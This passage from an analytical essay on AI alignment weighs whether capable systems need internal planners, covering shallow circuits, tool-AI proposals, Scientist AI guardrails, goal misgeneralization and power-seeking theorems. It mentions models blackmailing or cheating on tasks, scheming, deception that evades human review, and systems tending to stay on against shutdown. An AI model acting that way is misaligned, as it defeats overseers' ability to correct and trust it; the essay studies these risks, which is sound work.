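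The next claim is that each circuit is shallow, meaning that it performs few operations in sequence. Adding up 12,288 numbers in pairs takes 14 rounds, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. On this basis, niplav estimates that a large matrix multiplication in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, takes 13 or 14 steps. Each of the model's 96 layers has several such operations, so one pass is some thousands of steps deep. It also involves about 175 billion multiplications, nearly all of which happen in parallel.

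The circuits can also work in sequence, because each one's output can serve as input to others. Something has to choose which circuit runs next, and niplav infers that this choice is shallow too. The model applies whichever circuit fits the features of the problem that it can detect quickly and in parallel.

He thinks this matches what language models do when they are stuck. They try one strategy after another, and seldom use the details of a failed attempt to work out a complicated new one. He sees the same pattern in their misbehavior. When models have resorted to blackmail or cheated on a task, their actions looked opportunistic to him, with little attempt at concealment and no larger plan. This is one observer's impression of the models available in early 2026, and newer models could overturn it more easily than the rest of his case.

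If he is right, aligning a model means using training to strengthen its good circuits and weaken or delete its bad ones. The circuits are numerous but finite, and he suspects that standard methods, such as rewarding the model for answers that people prefer or training it to follow a written set of principles, already handle most of them. With no powerful optimizer inside, there would be less pressure toward extreme solutions that satisfy the letter of a goal but defeat its purpose. The model wouldn't be working against its developers, though they might still spend too little on training.

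Some research supports the claim about depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found that a language model's error falls in inverse proportion to its number of layers. Averaging independent guesses reduces squared error in the same way, so the average of ten guesses has a tenth of the squared error of one. Liu and colleagues think the layers probably do similar jobs and reduce error by averaging, rather than mostly building on each other's results. Belrose and Pope use a similar point to argue against expecting scheming, which seems to require chains of if-then reasoning that would be hard to carry out in a shallow network. Depth still matters for some tasks, as when a model calculated 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers.

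There is also some evidence that a small change to training can repair a bad tendency. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, but the researchers could only fix it because they knew what was wrong.

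niplav expresses several doubts himself. The proven results on superposition allow the number of circuits to grow only as a power of the network's width, while the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. He admits that there may be too few circuits to deal with the complexity of the world. His larger doubt concerns chain of thought, a model's written reasoning, and he says only that the extra steps it allows make the picture worse. He even allows that long chains of thought might make his whole theory irrelevant.

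In the comments, he explains why he nevertheless expects chain of thought to work poorly for planning. He pictures a row of copies of the same person, each of whom hears what has been said so far, thinks for about a second, then repeats it to the next copy with one word added. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* calculates that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. The layers within a pass exchange thousands of numbers, so a half-finished plan would lose nearly all its content if it had to be passed on in a single token.

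Other commenters pointed out that the model's memory includes activations from earlier passes as well as the words. If a model makes a decision in layer 20 at one token, later tokens can use it from layer 21 onward. These activations carry far more than 16.6 bits. But each handoff has to go to a higher layer, so in a model with 100 layers, a chain of reasoning can pass through at most about 100 handoffs before something has to go into the text. One commenter added that people also have small short-term memories and mostly rely on shallow heuristics, yet still carry out long plans.

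Composition is a more serious problem for the fourth premise. A commenter who accepted most of the model expected the circuits to be much shorter than niplav supposes, with many running in sequence and each one's output determining which runs next. The commenter thought such a structure could be "very agentic, when large enough". Logic gates are shallow too, and an engineer can build a chess program out of them. If enough circuits working together can search for plans, the system isn't a counterexample to the conjecture, and the small size of its parts doesn't make it safe.

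It is also unclear what it means for a single circuit to be aligned. Another commenter asked what an aligned circuit for addition would be. An honest accountant and an embezzler both use the same addition. Suppose that one circuit finds the name of a company's finance director, another imitates her style and a third fills in payment forms. Each is useful, and deleting any of them would make the product worse, but they can be combined to carry out fraud. Because the bad tendency lies in the combination, a developer can't get rid of it by finding and removing a bad circuit.

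Bad tendencies may not be confined to neat circuits either. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* describes tests of whether six circuits from earlier research preserve the model's behavior, how far that behavior is localized in them, and whether they contain anything unnecessary. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these standards, but those found in trained models met them only to varying degrees.

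Another objection is that good behavior may not carry over to new situations. A commenter argued that shallow circuits, in large enough numbers, can produce almost any behavior, so alignment achieved by adjusting them should hold mainly for inputs like those in training. If a model succeeds at a task only when its training data contains similar tasks, as Cunningham proposes in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, the same should be true of behaving well. The more a system resembles a lookup table, the more its good behavior depends on someone having foreseen the situation. For example, a model could be reliably honest with customers but have no settled tendency in a situation that no training example resembles.

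### The cost of checking every circuit

niplav offers an "extremely speculative" guess that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and suggests that thorough safety training could check all or nearly all of them. He doesn't estimate the cost, but a rough figure is easy to work out. A dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, needs about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹² per token. One check of 100 tokens for each of 10¹⁵ circuits would take

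10¹⁵ × 100 × 2 × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁹ operations

That is about 400 times the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates for the training of xAI's Grok 4.

The real cost of checking circuits one at a time should be much lower, for two reasons. A quadrillion is probably far too many. A commenter objected that what limits the number of circuits is how many will fit into the weights, and a quadrillion circuits in a trillion parameters would have a thousandth of a parameter each. *block structured computation in superposition* describes a way to fit about D²/d² circuits, each d neurons wide, into a network roughly D neurons wide, which is close to the most that a simple count of parameters allows. With GPT-3's width of 12,288 and circuits 16 neurons wide, this comes to 768², or about 590,000. If each circuit in the trillion-parameter model needs 1,000 parameters of its own,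 there is room for a billion. (Circuits that share parts could be more numerous.)

The other reason is that a single prompt activates many circuits. If each prompt tested 1,000 of them and no two prompts overlapped, a million prompts would cover the billion circuits. This would take 2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is very little compute for a large developer. Passing one test doesn't show that a circuit always behaves well, but the developer could run thousands of tests on each circuit.

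Testing combinations of circuits takes far more computation than testing each circuit alone. A prompt that activates 1,000 circuits also tests about 500,000 pairs, but a billion circuits form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Covering them once would take at least a trillion prompts and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, about 40% of the estimate for Grok 4. Covering every set of three would take 2 × 10³² operations, or 400,000 times that estimate. Each further circuit in the combination multiplies the number of operations by about a million, and the fraud described above needs three circuits. A model that reasons in text for an hour may use thousands, and their order also matters.

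An optimist could answer that nobody needs to check every combination, because training generalizes. A network trained on 992 sums learned to do the others, and a model trained on a few thousand examples not to commit fraud may also refuse in cases its developers never thought of. This is plausible and probably the best hope for making such systems safe. But it is a different argument from the fourth premise, which relies on tendencies staying local. If good behavior can spread from training examples to untested situations, bad behavior could too.

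## Whether a refutation would support tool-like AI

Several researchers have proposed building advanced AI as a tool-like system, which answers questions or performs bounded tasks and does not itself steer the world toward lasting outcomes. A refutation of the conjecture would not by itself support these proposals. It would show that a system can be competent without the internal organization of an agent, but that system would still behave like an agent, and the proposals are for systems that don't.

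| | Steers the world toward lasting outcomes | Answers questions or does a bounded task |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent-like structure** | A planner that runs a company's supply chain | A planner that finds one driving route and stops |
| **No agent-like structure** | A lookup table that copies the supply-chain planner's every action | A pure predictor, such as a network that forecasts tomorrow's rain |

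The conjecture concerns only the left-hand column, and says that nearly every system there belongs in the top row. A refutation would put more of them in the bottom row. It wouldn't tell us how much the systems on the right can do, and the tool proposals depend on their being able to do a great deal. (The rain forecaster may well contain a world model. It is in the bottom row because it has no plans to search for and nothing it is trying to bring about.)

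### A route finder that plans but doesn't drive

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his main example, Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and traffic and then displays the best one. The user is free to ignore it.

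*Tools versus agents* quotes his general description, in which both kinds of system first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given the data. An agent then carries out A, while a tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely results of A and which other actions would score well.

Like the driverless taxi, Karnofsky's tool therefore has agent-like structure, or something close to it. He thought the tool was safe because it displays its answer instead of acting on it, and that argument doesn't depend on whether the conjecture is true.

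A refutation could even make Karnofsky's tool harder to build. He wanted it to show the alternatives and their likely outcomes, but a system that goes straight from a situation to an action may never have worked out any alternatives. A taxi driver who turns left out of habit can't say how long the other road would have taken. Karnofsky observed that in most or all modern software, programmers can separate calculating an action from executing it. That was true of route finders in 2012, but a trained network that only outputs actions may have no such calculation to display.

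Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, replied that a very capable planning tool would be about as hard to make safe as an agent. The tool would need to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without checking every possibility, and explain those plans. Explanation alone is difficult. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could justify a pawn move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations.

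Suppose the designers also score the tool on how its reports affect the user. Yudkowsky repeated a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that he will certainly die of it soon, and his predicted reaction is suicide, which would remove the disease at no cost. A search inside the tool could find that report. So could a training process that rewarded tools for cheap cures, even if the finished tool did no searching. A refutation would make it less likely that a search inside the tool finds the report, but no less likely that training does.

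Other readers thought Yudkowsky was still describing an agent, since a program that ranks treatments by a fixed formula doesn't factor in the patient's reaction. This argument is a good defense of existing tools, but it is less convincing for a tool that has to decide how to explain a plan no human could check.

### Services without a central agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform some task. Together they could eventually do anything people want from advanced AI, including developing new services. Agents would be one class of product among many, with no special role in driving progress.

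Drexler uses language translation as his example of a service that could be safe and better than any human. The example also shows why he doesn't object to broad world knowledge. A translator with knowledge of rivers and finance will make fewer mistakes with the word "bank", and it still only translates. As with Karnofsky's tool, the safety comes from the limited task, and a service could contain a planner.

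The proposal instead requires that people can divide most valuable work into bounded tasks, and that the services don't together form an agent. Drexler argues that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent maximizing its own utility, but he says the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behavior need further study.

A refutation wouldn't provide those conditions. Suppose one service forecasts a shop's sales, another sets its prices and a third orders its stock. If the owner connects them in a loop and stops monitoring them, together they run the shop and belong in the left-hand column of the table, even if an inspection of the forecaster finds no planner.

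### A scientist with a world model and no goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. They say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goals, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, has no goals, and can act only by stating probabilities.

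It has a world model, which generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory's weight depends on how well it fits the data and how short it is, and the weight halves for every additional bit of length. If two theories fit equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

The inference machine averages over the theories. Suppose two theories about a new drug have equal weight. One predicts a 40% chance of serious harm, and the other predicts none. Scientist AI should report 20%. An ordinary network could fit the same data by learning only the second theory, and would then report that the drug is safe.

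These advantages come from having an explicit world model, so a finding that competence needs no unified world model would not support the case for Scientist AI. People are supposed to be able to question Scientist AI's theories, and its caution comes from considering several of them at once. A system made of disconnected heuristics might answer familiar questions as accurately without offering either theories to question or this kind of caution.

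Such a finding would also weaken one practical reason for building Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues expect an explicit world model to reduce the amount of real data a system needs, because stating how the world works takes less information than answering every question about it. (The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network.) They acknowledge that this approach has generally been less successful when a system had to learn the world model for itself. If another system could reach the same competence without an explicit world model, the case for Scientist AI would have to rest on safety.

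The inference machine is also a neural network, so it might not use the laws in the world model. The orbit predictor described earlier learned to make excellent forecasts without organizing them around Newton's law. An inference machine trained on simulated orbits might take similar shortcuts, even with the law written out in the world model. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by noting that the simulations can include rare situations, such as a rocket pushing a planet off course, and that the training objective has a single best solution, which the network should approach as it gets more computing power. But they accept that any real network will only approximate that solution.

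### A bound on dangerous predictors

The follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), tries to prove that its proposed training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone releases its answers. The data also distinguish "this author wrote X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them.

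The proof groups possible predictors into bands with similar scores on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

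R should be small because a predictor is dangerous, in the paper's sense, only if it underestimates harm on many questions in a coordinated way. In an idealized case from the appendix, errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose there are 1,000 independent directions and only 10 matter for harm. On average, 1% of the squared error will lie in those 10. By the paper's formula, the chance that at least 10% of it does is below 10⁻³¹.

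The argument depends heavily on the idealization, and the paper warns that it can fail if the training objective hardly penalizes the harmful errors. Like the counting arguments about scheming, it starts from the share of possible systems that are dangerous, but it at least has a separate term for what training favors. The theorem also assumes a limit on C, and the reason for expecting C to be small is the informal argument that no part of the training signal points toward dangerous predictors.

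The result also doesn't cover misuse, hazards that aren't evident from the data, or the safety of any agent that someone builds around the predictor. The paper lists requirements for labeling the data but doesn't give a finished algorithm, so the argument is conditional and concerns a system that nobody has yet fully specified.

The bound applies to harmful errors from any cause, including a hidden optimizer inside the network, so it doesn't assume the conjecture is false. But C may depend on whether the conjecture is true. If training for accuracy tended to produce inner planners with their own goals, C could be large even though nobody had rewarded the predictor for its effects on the world.

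### Whether a competent tool must contain an agent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that tools might only seem safe. Tools might need very powerful internal search to replace agents, and a sophisticated search would also plan how to search. A tool's search for a proof could produce a plan that starts with getting more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt it. The writer Gwern quotes this passage in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

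A general refutation would weaken this argument, because it would show that training can usually produce great competence without a powerful internal search. The result would carry over to some tools, because an engineer can print a policy's actions instead of executing them. If a system can run a supply chain without a planner inside, the same system can advise a manager on the next order without one. (By the theorem of Richens and colleagues, it might still have to contain a good deal of knowledge about its environment.)

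This is the strongest support a refutation could give the tool proposals. An isolated counterexample would give much less, and entanglement wouldn't help, since an entangled tool could still plan to get more computers.

Even a general refutation wouldn't make prediction safe by itself. Gwern writes that the worry about inner agents seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved good at imitating agents. A model that predicts what a ruthless negotiator would write will produce ruthless negotiation, whether or not it plans. The 2026 proposal is meant to avoid this by labeling text as something a person said, but the label has to work on subjects where the training data contain few directly verified facts.

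### Users who want agents

Gwern's main objection to tool AI is economic. People usually want a result, and advice is a substitute for it. A driver, for example, wants to arrive and would rather not follow directions. People also slow decisions down. If a trader's approval takes up half the time of each decision, better software can at most double the speed. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes were increasingly deciding games.

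A refutation wouldn't remove this objection. A user can add agency from outside, just as the programs around a language model can add search. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could do this with Scientist AI. The user asks it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened, and asks again. If a refutation led developers to systems that produce competent actions directly, users would have to do even less to turn them into agents.

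Drexler replies that competition gives organizations little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that asking a person will often be economical. This is plausible for rare, slow decisions. A company that chooses a factory site once a year loses little if its directors deliberate for a week. It is less plausible for trading or computer security, where a minute's delay can matter. According to the 2025 paper, the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents, which is closer to what Gwern predicted.

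The defenders of Scientist AI accept that people will want agents, and they try to control which part of the system acts as one. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an outer program, or scaffold, that proposes installing a software patch. The scaffold has the goal and makes the plan, while the predictor estimates what the patch would do. A guardrail can then block the action if the predicted harm is too high.

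The 2026 version of the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without releasing an answer, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. If withholding an answer leaves a 1% chance of harm and releasing it makes the chance 1.2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.18. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would allow the answer. But if ten such answers each raised the log-odds by the same amount, the chance of harm would reach about 6%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, and their bound concerns that limit.

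The predictor may not be an agent, but the scaffold and predictor together are. This arrangement is still an improvement if the goal is written in code that people can read. But users don't have to keep the guardrail, and the 2025 paper says technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it chooses its own data. Suppose a material fails at some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees. An experimenter who always tests the middle of the remaining range can find that temperature to within a degree in seven tests. Choosing temperatures at random would take on the order of a hundred tests.

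But choosing a measurement is a much narrower action than running a company. Scientist AI could suggest the next temperature and let a person or a scaffold run the test. Gwern uses "agent" broadly enough to include a network that chooses which part of an image to examine, so some of the intellectual advantages of agents don't require the sort of agency that tool proposals try to avoid.

Both sides cite AlphaGo. Gwern points out that it reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Bengio and colleagues attribute that improvement to the practice games it could generate from the known rules. Those games had no effect on the outside world, so AlphaGo shows the value of acting within an accurate model, but not that a system can safely get the same benefit when it has to discover the rules by acting in the real world.

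### Answers that change what they describe

The second major objection is that a tool can steer the world through the people who follow its advice. Route finders can do this without misleading anyone. Gwern mentions Braess's paradox, in which drivers who each choose the fastest route slow everyone down.

Suppose 4,000 drivers have two routes to work. Each route has a wide road that takes 45 minutes and a narrow bridge that takes one minute for every hundred drivers on it. If half the drivers take each route, everyone arrives in 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the city opens a short link that lets drivers use both bridges and skip the wide roads. A bridge never takes more than 40 minutes, so using both is always the fastest choice for any one driver. When all the drivers do this, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. An app that correctly told each driver the fastest route would therefore make everyone's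 trip 15 minutes longer than it was before the link opened.

Training can select for this influence. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning, which accounts for a recommendation's later effects. Gwern quotes the work's lead author saying that the new system could "lead the users toward a different state" and that it was YouTube's biggest single-launch improvement in two years. The recommender didn't need an inner planner for this, because the training process could select whatever changed people's viewing.

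Drexler answers that developers can optimize advice for its results without optimizing it to make people accept it. Imagine a treatment that cures 80% of the patients who take it. If a plain description persuades 30% of patients to take it and a frightening one persuades 90%, the treatment cures 24% of all patients with the plain description and 72% with the frightening one. Training on the overall cure rate would therefore favor the frightening description, but training on the cure rate among patients who take the treatment would favor neither, because that rate is 80% either way. Drexler admits, however, that competition may still favor systems with "perversely appealing messages".

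Forecasts raise a harder problem because publishing one can make it true. Suppose depositors withdraw their money if a trusted system puts a bank's chance of failure above 50%. The bank has a 90% chance of failing if they withdraw and a 5% chance if they don't. A published forecast of either 5% or 90% would therefore be accurate. Training only for accuracy would not favor either forecast, but which one the system publishes may determine whether the bank survives.

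In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The 2026 design instead has the predictor estimate the effects of publishing each number and leaves the scaffold to choose which to publish. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which addresses the same problem, agrees that the multiple answers in this design arise in the scaffold, not the predictor.

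The scaffold might have a rule to publish the accurate forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which here is the 5% forecast. This is still steering, but people chose the direction and can inspect the rule. Bengio and colleagues require such rules to be explicit and open to audit. Without that requirement, someone who had bet against the bank could publish the 90% forecast, which would also be accurate.

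## How a system without search or a stored goal can still be misaligned

YouTube's recommender could steer its viewers without an inner planner because its training rewarded the steering. A system can also go wrong when its training rewards exactly what the developers want, by learning a rule that gives the right results in training and different ones later. If such a rule needs neither search nor a stored goal, much of the alignment problem would remain even if the conjecture were refuted, and the optimist's premise that the danger lies in agent-like structure would be too strong.

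### A lander that follows red ground

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which argued that selection favors search, also introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that searches through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Matthew Barnett soon objected that the term was too narrow.

Humans were supposed to be the standard example, since evolution selected them for reproduction and they pursue other things. But Barnett thought that someone looking for food or chatting with a friend seldom scores a list of options against an explicit objective. He also described a small network that learns a maze game in which going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. The network could follow the wall until a key comes into view, then move toward it. An observer might conclude that it was maximizing the number of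 keys it collected, although it was only applying a simple heuristic.

Barnett wanted researchers to worry instead about "malign generalization". This happens when a system trained for one purpose does something else after release, with results so bad that its developers would have preferred it to fail completely.

One commenter replied that terrorists who plan an attack surely do search for actions that serve a goal. Barnett agreed that some groups may deliberate this way, but said he was talking about most of what people do. Another commenter doubted that "most" was the right test. A prisoner might read, exercise and complain about the weather for 23 hours a day, then spend an hour working on his escape. He lives much like an inmate with no plans to leave, but the prison has to guard him almost as if he plotted all day. Similarly, a finding that an AI system does nearly all its work without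 search would not show that it was safe.

One of the 2019 paper's authors accepted that the practical worry was broader than mesa-optimization, but still wanted to keep one claim from the theory: a system's goals, whatever they consist of, can differ from what its training rewarded.

Barnett's critics had asked for a realistic example without a mesa-optimizer, and in 2020 he offered a thought experiment. Developers use trial and reward to teach an agent to land a spacecraft in a simple video game. A landing pad is any patch of ground between two flags, but every pad in training also happens to be red. The agent could then learn these rules:

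- If the red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%.
- If the red ground is to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right one at 45%.
- If the red ground is directly below, run both thrusters at 35%.

The agent checks which rule applies, follows it, and checks again. It doesn't compare plans or store a goal. Now suppose that someone paints the pad blue and a nearby crater red. The agent will fly skillfully past the pad and come down in the crater. (Barnett conceded that a gentle landing in a crater is hardly a catastrophe, and suggested imagining a vehicle that drives into one.)

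This failure seems to be more than incompetence because, as Barnett pointed out, the agent located the red ground perfectly well. Barnett did use the word "mistaken", and the agent is wrong about where the pad is. But more information usually corrects a mistaken belief, whereas a better camera would only help this agent find red craters sooner.

### Whether the heuristics are searches

Three thruster rules are too simple to be dangerous, but Barnett argued that the same kind of outer loop could run a very capable agent if it could call on powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or computes the fastest route to Paris. A commenter objected that computing a route is a search. Barnett agreed, but said the misalignment would come from the outer rule that decides which subroutine to run. For example, a travel program could plan an excellent route to the wrong city because it had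 learned to choose destinations by the color of a pin on a map.

Evan Hubinger, lead author on the 2019 paper, thought this was still optimization, with an objective that changes from case to case. Barnett answered that one can describe anything this way. For example, a calculator maximizes the probability of producing whatever outputs its code produces, but that description doesn't explain how it works.

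Hubinger's more important objection was that a system probably needs optimization to become capable enough to be a serious risk, though he was unsure. Another commenter argued that agents made only of heuristics were possible in principle but wouldn't be competitive. If heuristics alone worked as well as search in complex environments, evolution could have given people only heuristics.

These objections succeed against Barnett's examples, neither of which is a highly capable system without search. The lander doesn't search but can do only one thing, and the agent that finds its way to Paris is capable but does search. A general refutation of the conjecture, however, would show that highly capable systems without search exist and that training usually produces them. Hubinger's doubt is close to the conjecture, so an optimist who welcomes a refutation can't also rely on that doubt.

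Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarized both of Barnett's posts for a newsletter, agreed that powerful agents might follow heuristics, and noted that people with different intuitions were unconvinced. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful systems would be optimizers in the 2019 sense, but he expected them to have the problem of malign generalization anyway. (He had discussed the subject with Barnett beforehand, and warned readers not to count his agreement as independent evidence.)

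Another example from the comments was the ant death spiral, in which ants that follow the trail of the ants in front can end up marching in a circle until they die. Each ant's routine is simple and usually useful, and together the ants carry out a kind of search for food. The spiral isn't obvious in advance from the routine. The colony stops doing anything useful, so this is more like a machine jamming than the lander's skilled failure. But it shows that someone who checks each part of a system can miss what the parts do together.

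### Defining the failure by behavior

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem in terms of behavior alone, so a model can meet the definition without representing a goal internally. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would make it do the task well there. Its behavior is consistent with the goal of doing a task if it already does the task well there without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behavior is consistent with some other goal instead.

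Barnett's lander would count as misaligned if a few practice landings on blue pads were enough to correct it. If it lost control and fell, that would be a failure of capability.

An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows the difference well. An agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed every time. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, a bot that knew the order also went around the spheres, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot and kept losing reward, even though it could observe its past reward. It still navigated around obstacles without difficulty.

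When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The agent that skillfully followed the wrong bot did much worse. It ended with a reward far below zero, while an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with 0 or 1.

In another experiment, an agent collected apples in a small grid while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that ran into it. Agents trained on games of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around them, and they learned to collect shields. When these agents played games of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200. More varied training solved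 this problem, much as moving the coin solved it for the agent that had learned to run to the right.

These experiments don't show that the agents lacked search, because Shah and colleagues did not look for planning inside them, and the Sokoban agent shows that ordinary training can produce planning. Their definition is useful here because it would still apply if the conjecture were refuted. If a competent system consisted only of heuristics, one could still ask which task it performed in a new setting and whether that was the right one.

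Shah and colleagues' account has weaknesses. They call their definition of capability provisional, and "a little tuning" has no exact limit. Several goals may fit the same behavior, so an observer who knows that a system has the wrong goal may not know which goal it has.

### Why most settings keep options open

An unintended goal could be harmless. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason to expect many different goals to lead to similar behavior, and its theorem requires neither search nor a stored goal.

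Suppose that Pac-Man, the character in the maze game, can go left and die at once when he meets a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Some rule gives each outcome a score and picks the highest. With scores of 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Outcome chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
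| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man stays alive in four of the six cases. In the other two he goes to the ghost, but swapping the ghost's score with either the cherry's or the apple's would keep him alive. Turner and Tadepalli call going right "power-seeking" because it keeps him alive with a choice of fruit, whereas dying would leave him no choices.

The theorem generalizes this. Take any rule with adjustable parameters and two sets of outcomes, A and B. Suppose that for every setting in which the rule favors A, there are n ways of rearranging the parameters that make it favor B, and that no two of these rearrangements produce the same setting. Then, among all the rearrangements of any given setting,

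number that favor B ≥ n × number that favor A

The proof matches each setting that favors A with a separate set of n settings that favor B, so at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. In the example, n is 2.

The proof doesn't depend on how the rule works. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6, chooses the ghost if the number is 1, and chooses the fruit otherwise. This is a six-row lookup table, and five of its six settings keep Pac-Man alive. A rule that always chooses the ghost, whatever its parameters, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

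When the rule involves training, the training process can be aimed at different targets, and power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. That policy can be completely rigid, as long as training with a different reward would have produced a different one. A lookup table that a planner filled in would fit this description. Wentworth's version of the conjecture instead puts a module that can accept many goals inside the system.

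Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better training methods are more retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the early learning algorithm DQN never got out of the first room, so no change to the rewards could have sent it elsewhere. A method that explores well can learn to stay for a key if keys earn more reward, or to leave for a sword if swords do. Many more final results are possible outside the room than inside it, so most ways of setting the rewards would teach a good enough learner to leave.

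But the theorem's conclusion depends on what the parameters change. Suppose that only one of the game's five moves keeps the player alive. If the parameters determine only his first move, most settings kill him, because the other four moves lead to death. He tends to survive only if the parameters determine which outcome he ends up in. The theorem therefore implies little about a system of reflexes, but a good deal about one that reliably reaches distant outcomes. So it depends on agent-like behavior, which a counterexample to the conjecture would have by definition.

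### Training does not shuffle its settings

The theorem lets one exclude settings that nobody would use, but it doesn't weight the rest by how likely training is to use them, so its counts are not probabilities. If a developer uses one of the two ghost settings in 90% of her runs, Pac-Man will die in 90% of them, even though most settings would save him. The counting arguments about scheming have the same gap.

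Turner himself later made a similar criticism of an argument that assumed training picks at random from the goals that fit its data. He had studied a network trained to move a mouse through mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. A huge number of goals fit those mazes, including one that values the cheese in them but the bottom-left square in any new maze. Most of these goals would not lead the mouse to cheese in a new maze. But in new mazes the mouse tended to go to the top right, and it sought cheese more strongly once it got there. Turner had predicted this by considering which behavior training had reinforced.

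A defender of the argument replied that assuming a randomly chosen goal might not predict where the mouse would go, but could still predict a tendency to keep options open. Turner accepted that this followed from the assumption, but he thought the assumption was improbable, which made the conclusion less probable too.

The theorem is therefore weak evidence about what a carefully trained system will do. It is more useful against the assumption that a system needs a planner to avoid being switched off or to acquire resources. If training selects systems for results that require staying on, they will tend to stay on, whether or not anything inside them represents a reason to do so.

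### Messy goals and harmless parts

Many systems may fall between a planner with a goal and a list of reflexes. Carlsmith calls goal-directedness "clean" if one can separate a system's goal from the rest of its thinking, as the idea of a goal slot assumes. He calls it "messy" if it emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that become active in particular situations. The difference is one of degree, and he puts humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do a task they have never tried, but they also take a cookie because they walked past the jar.

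Carlsmith expects AI systems to face competing pressures, with the need to adapt to many environments favoring explicit reasoning about goals and the need to perform quickly in a narrow range of environments favoring heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail with cryptocurrency. He therefore thinks even somewhat superhuman systems could remain messy to some extent. He says messy systems can still seek power, since humans are messy and do so.

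Mess does make scheming less likely. If goals and skills are mixed together, training can't turn an honest system into a schemer by making one small change to its goal. A schemer might also perform worse. Carlsmith imagines an animal-rights advocate who works on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. However hard he tries, his distress will probably make him slower than a colleague who enjoys the work. A schemer also has to work out that behaving well now will serve its goal later, which takes more explicit reasoning than following good habits. None of this makes the lander's kind of failure less likely.

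Training away every deceptive part of a messy system may not make it honest. *Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) argues that such a system may deceive without having a deceptive part. In Soares's story, an AI sends experiment instructions to a biology laboratory with human staff. Its developers have trained it so thoroughly against deception that it automatically shuts down any thought about avoiding human review.

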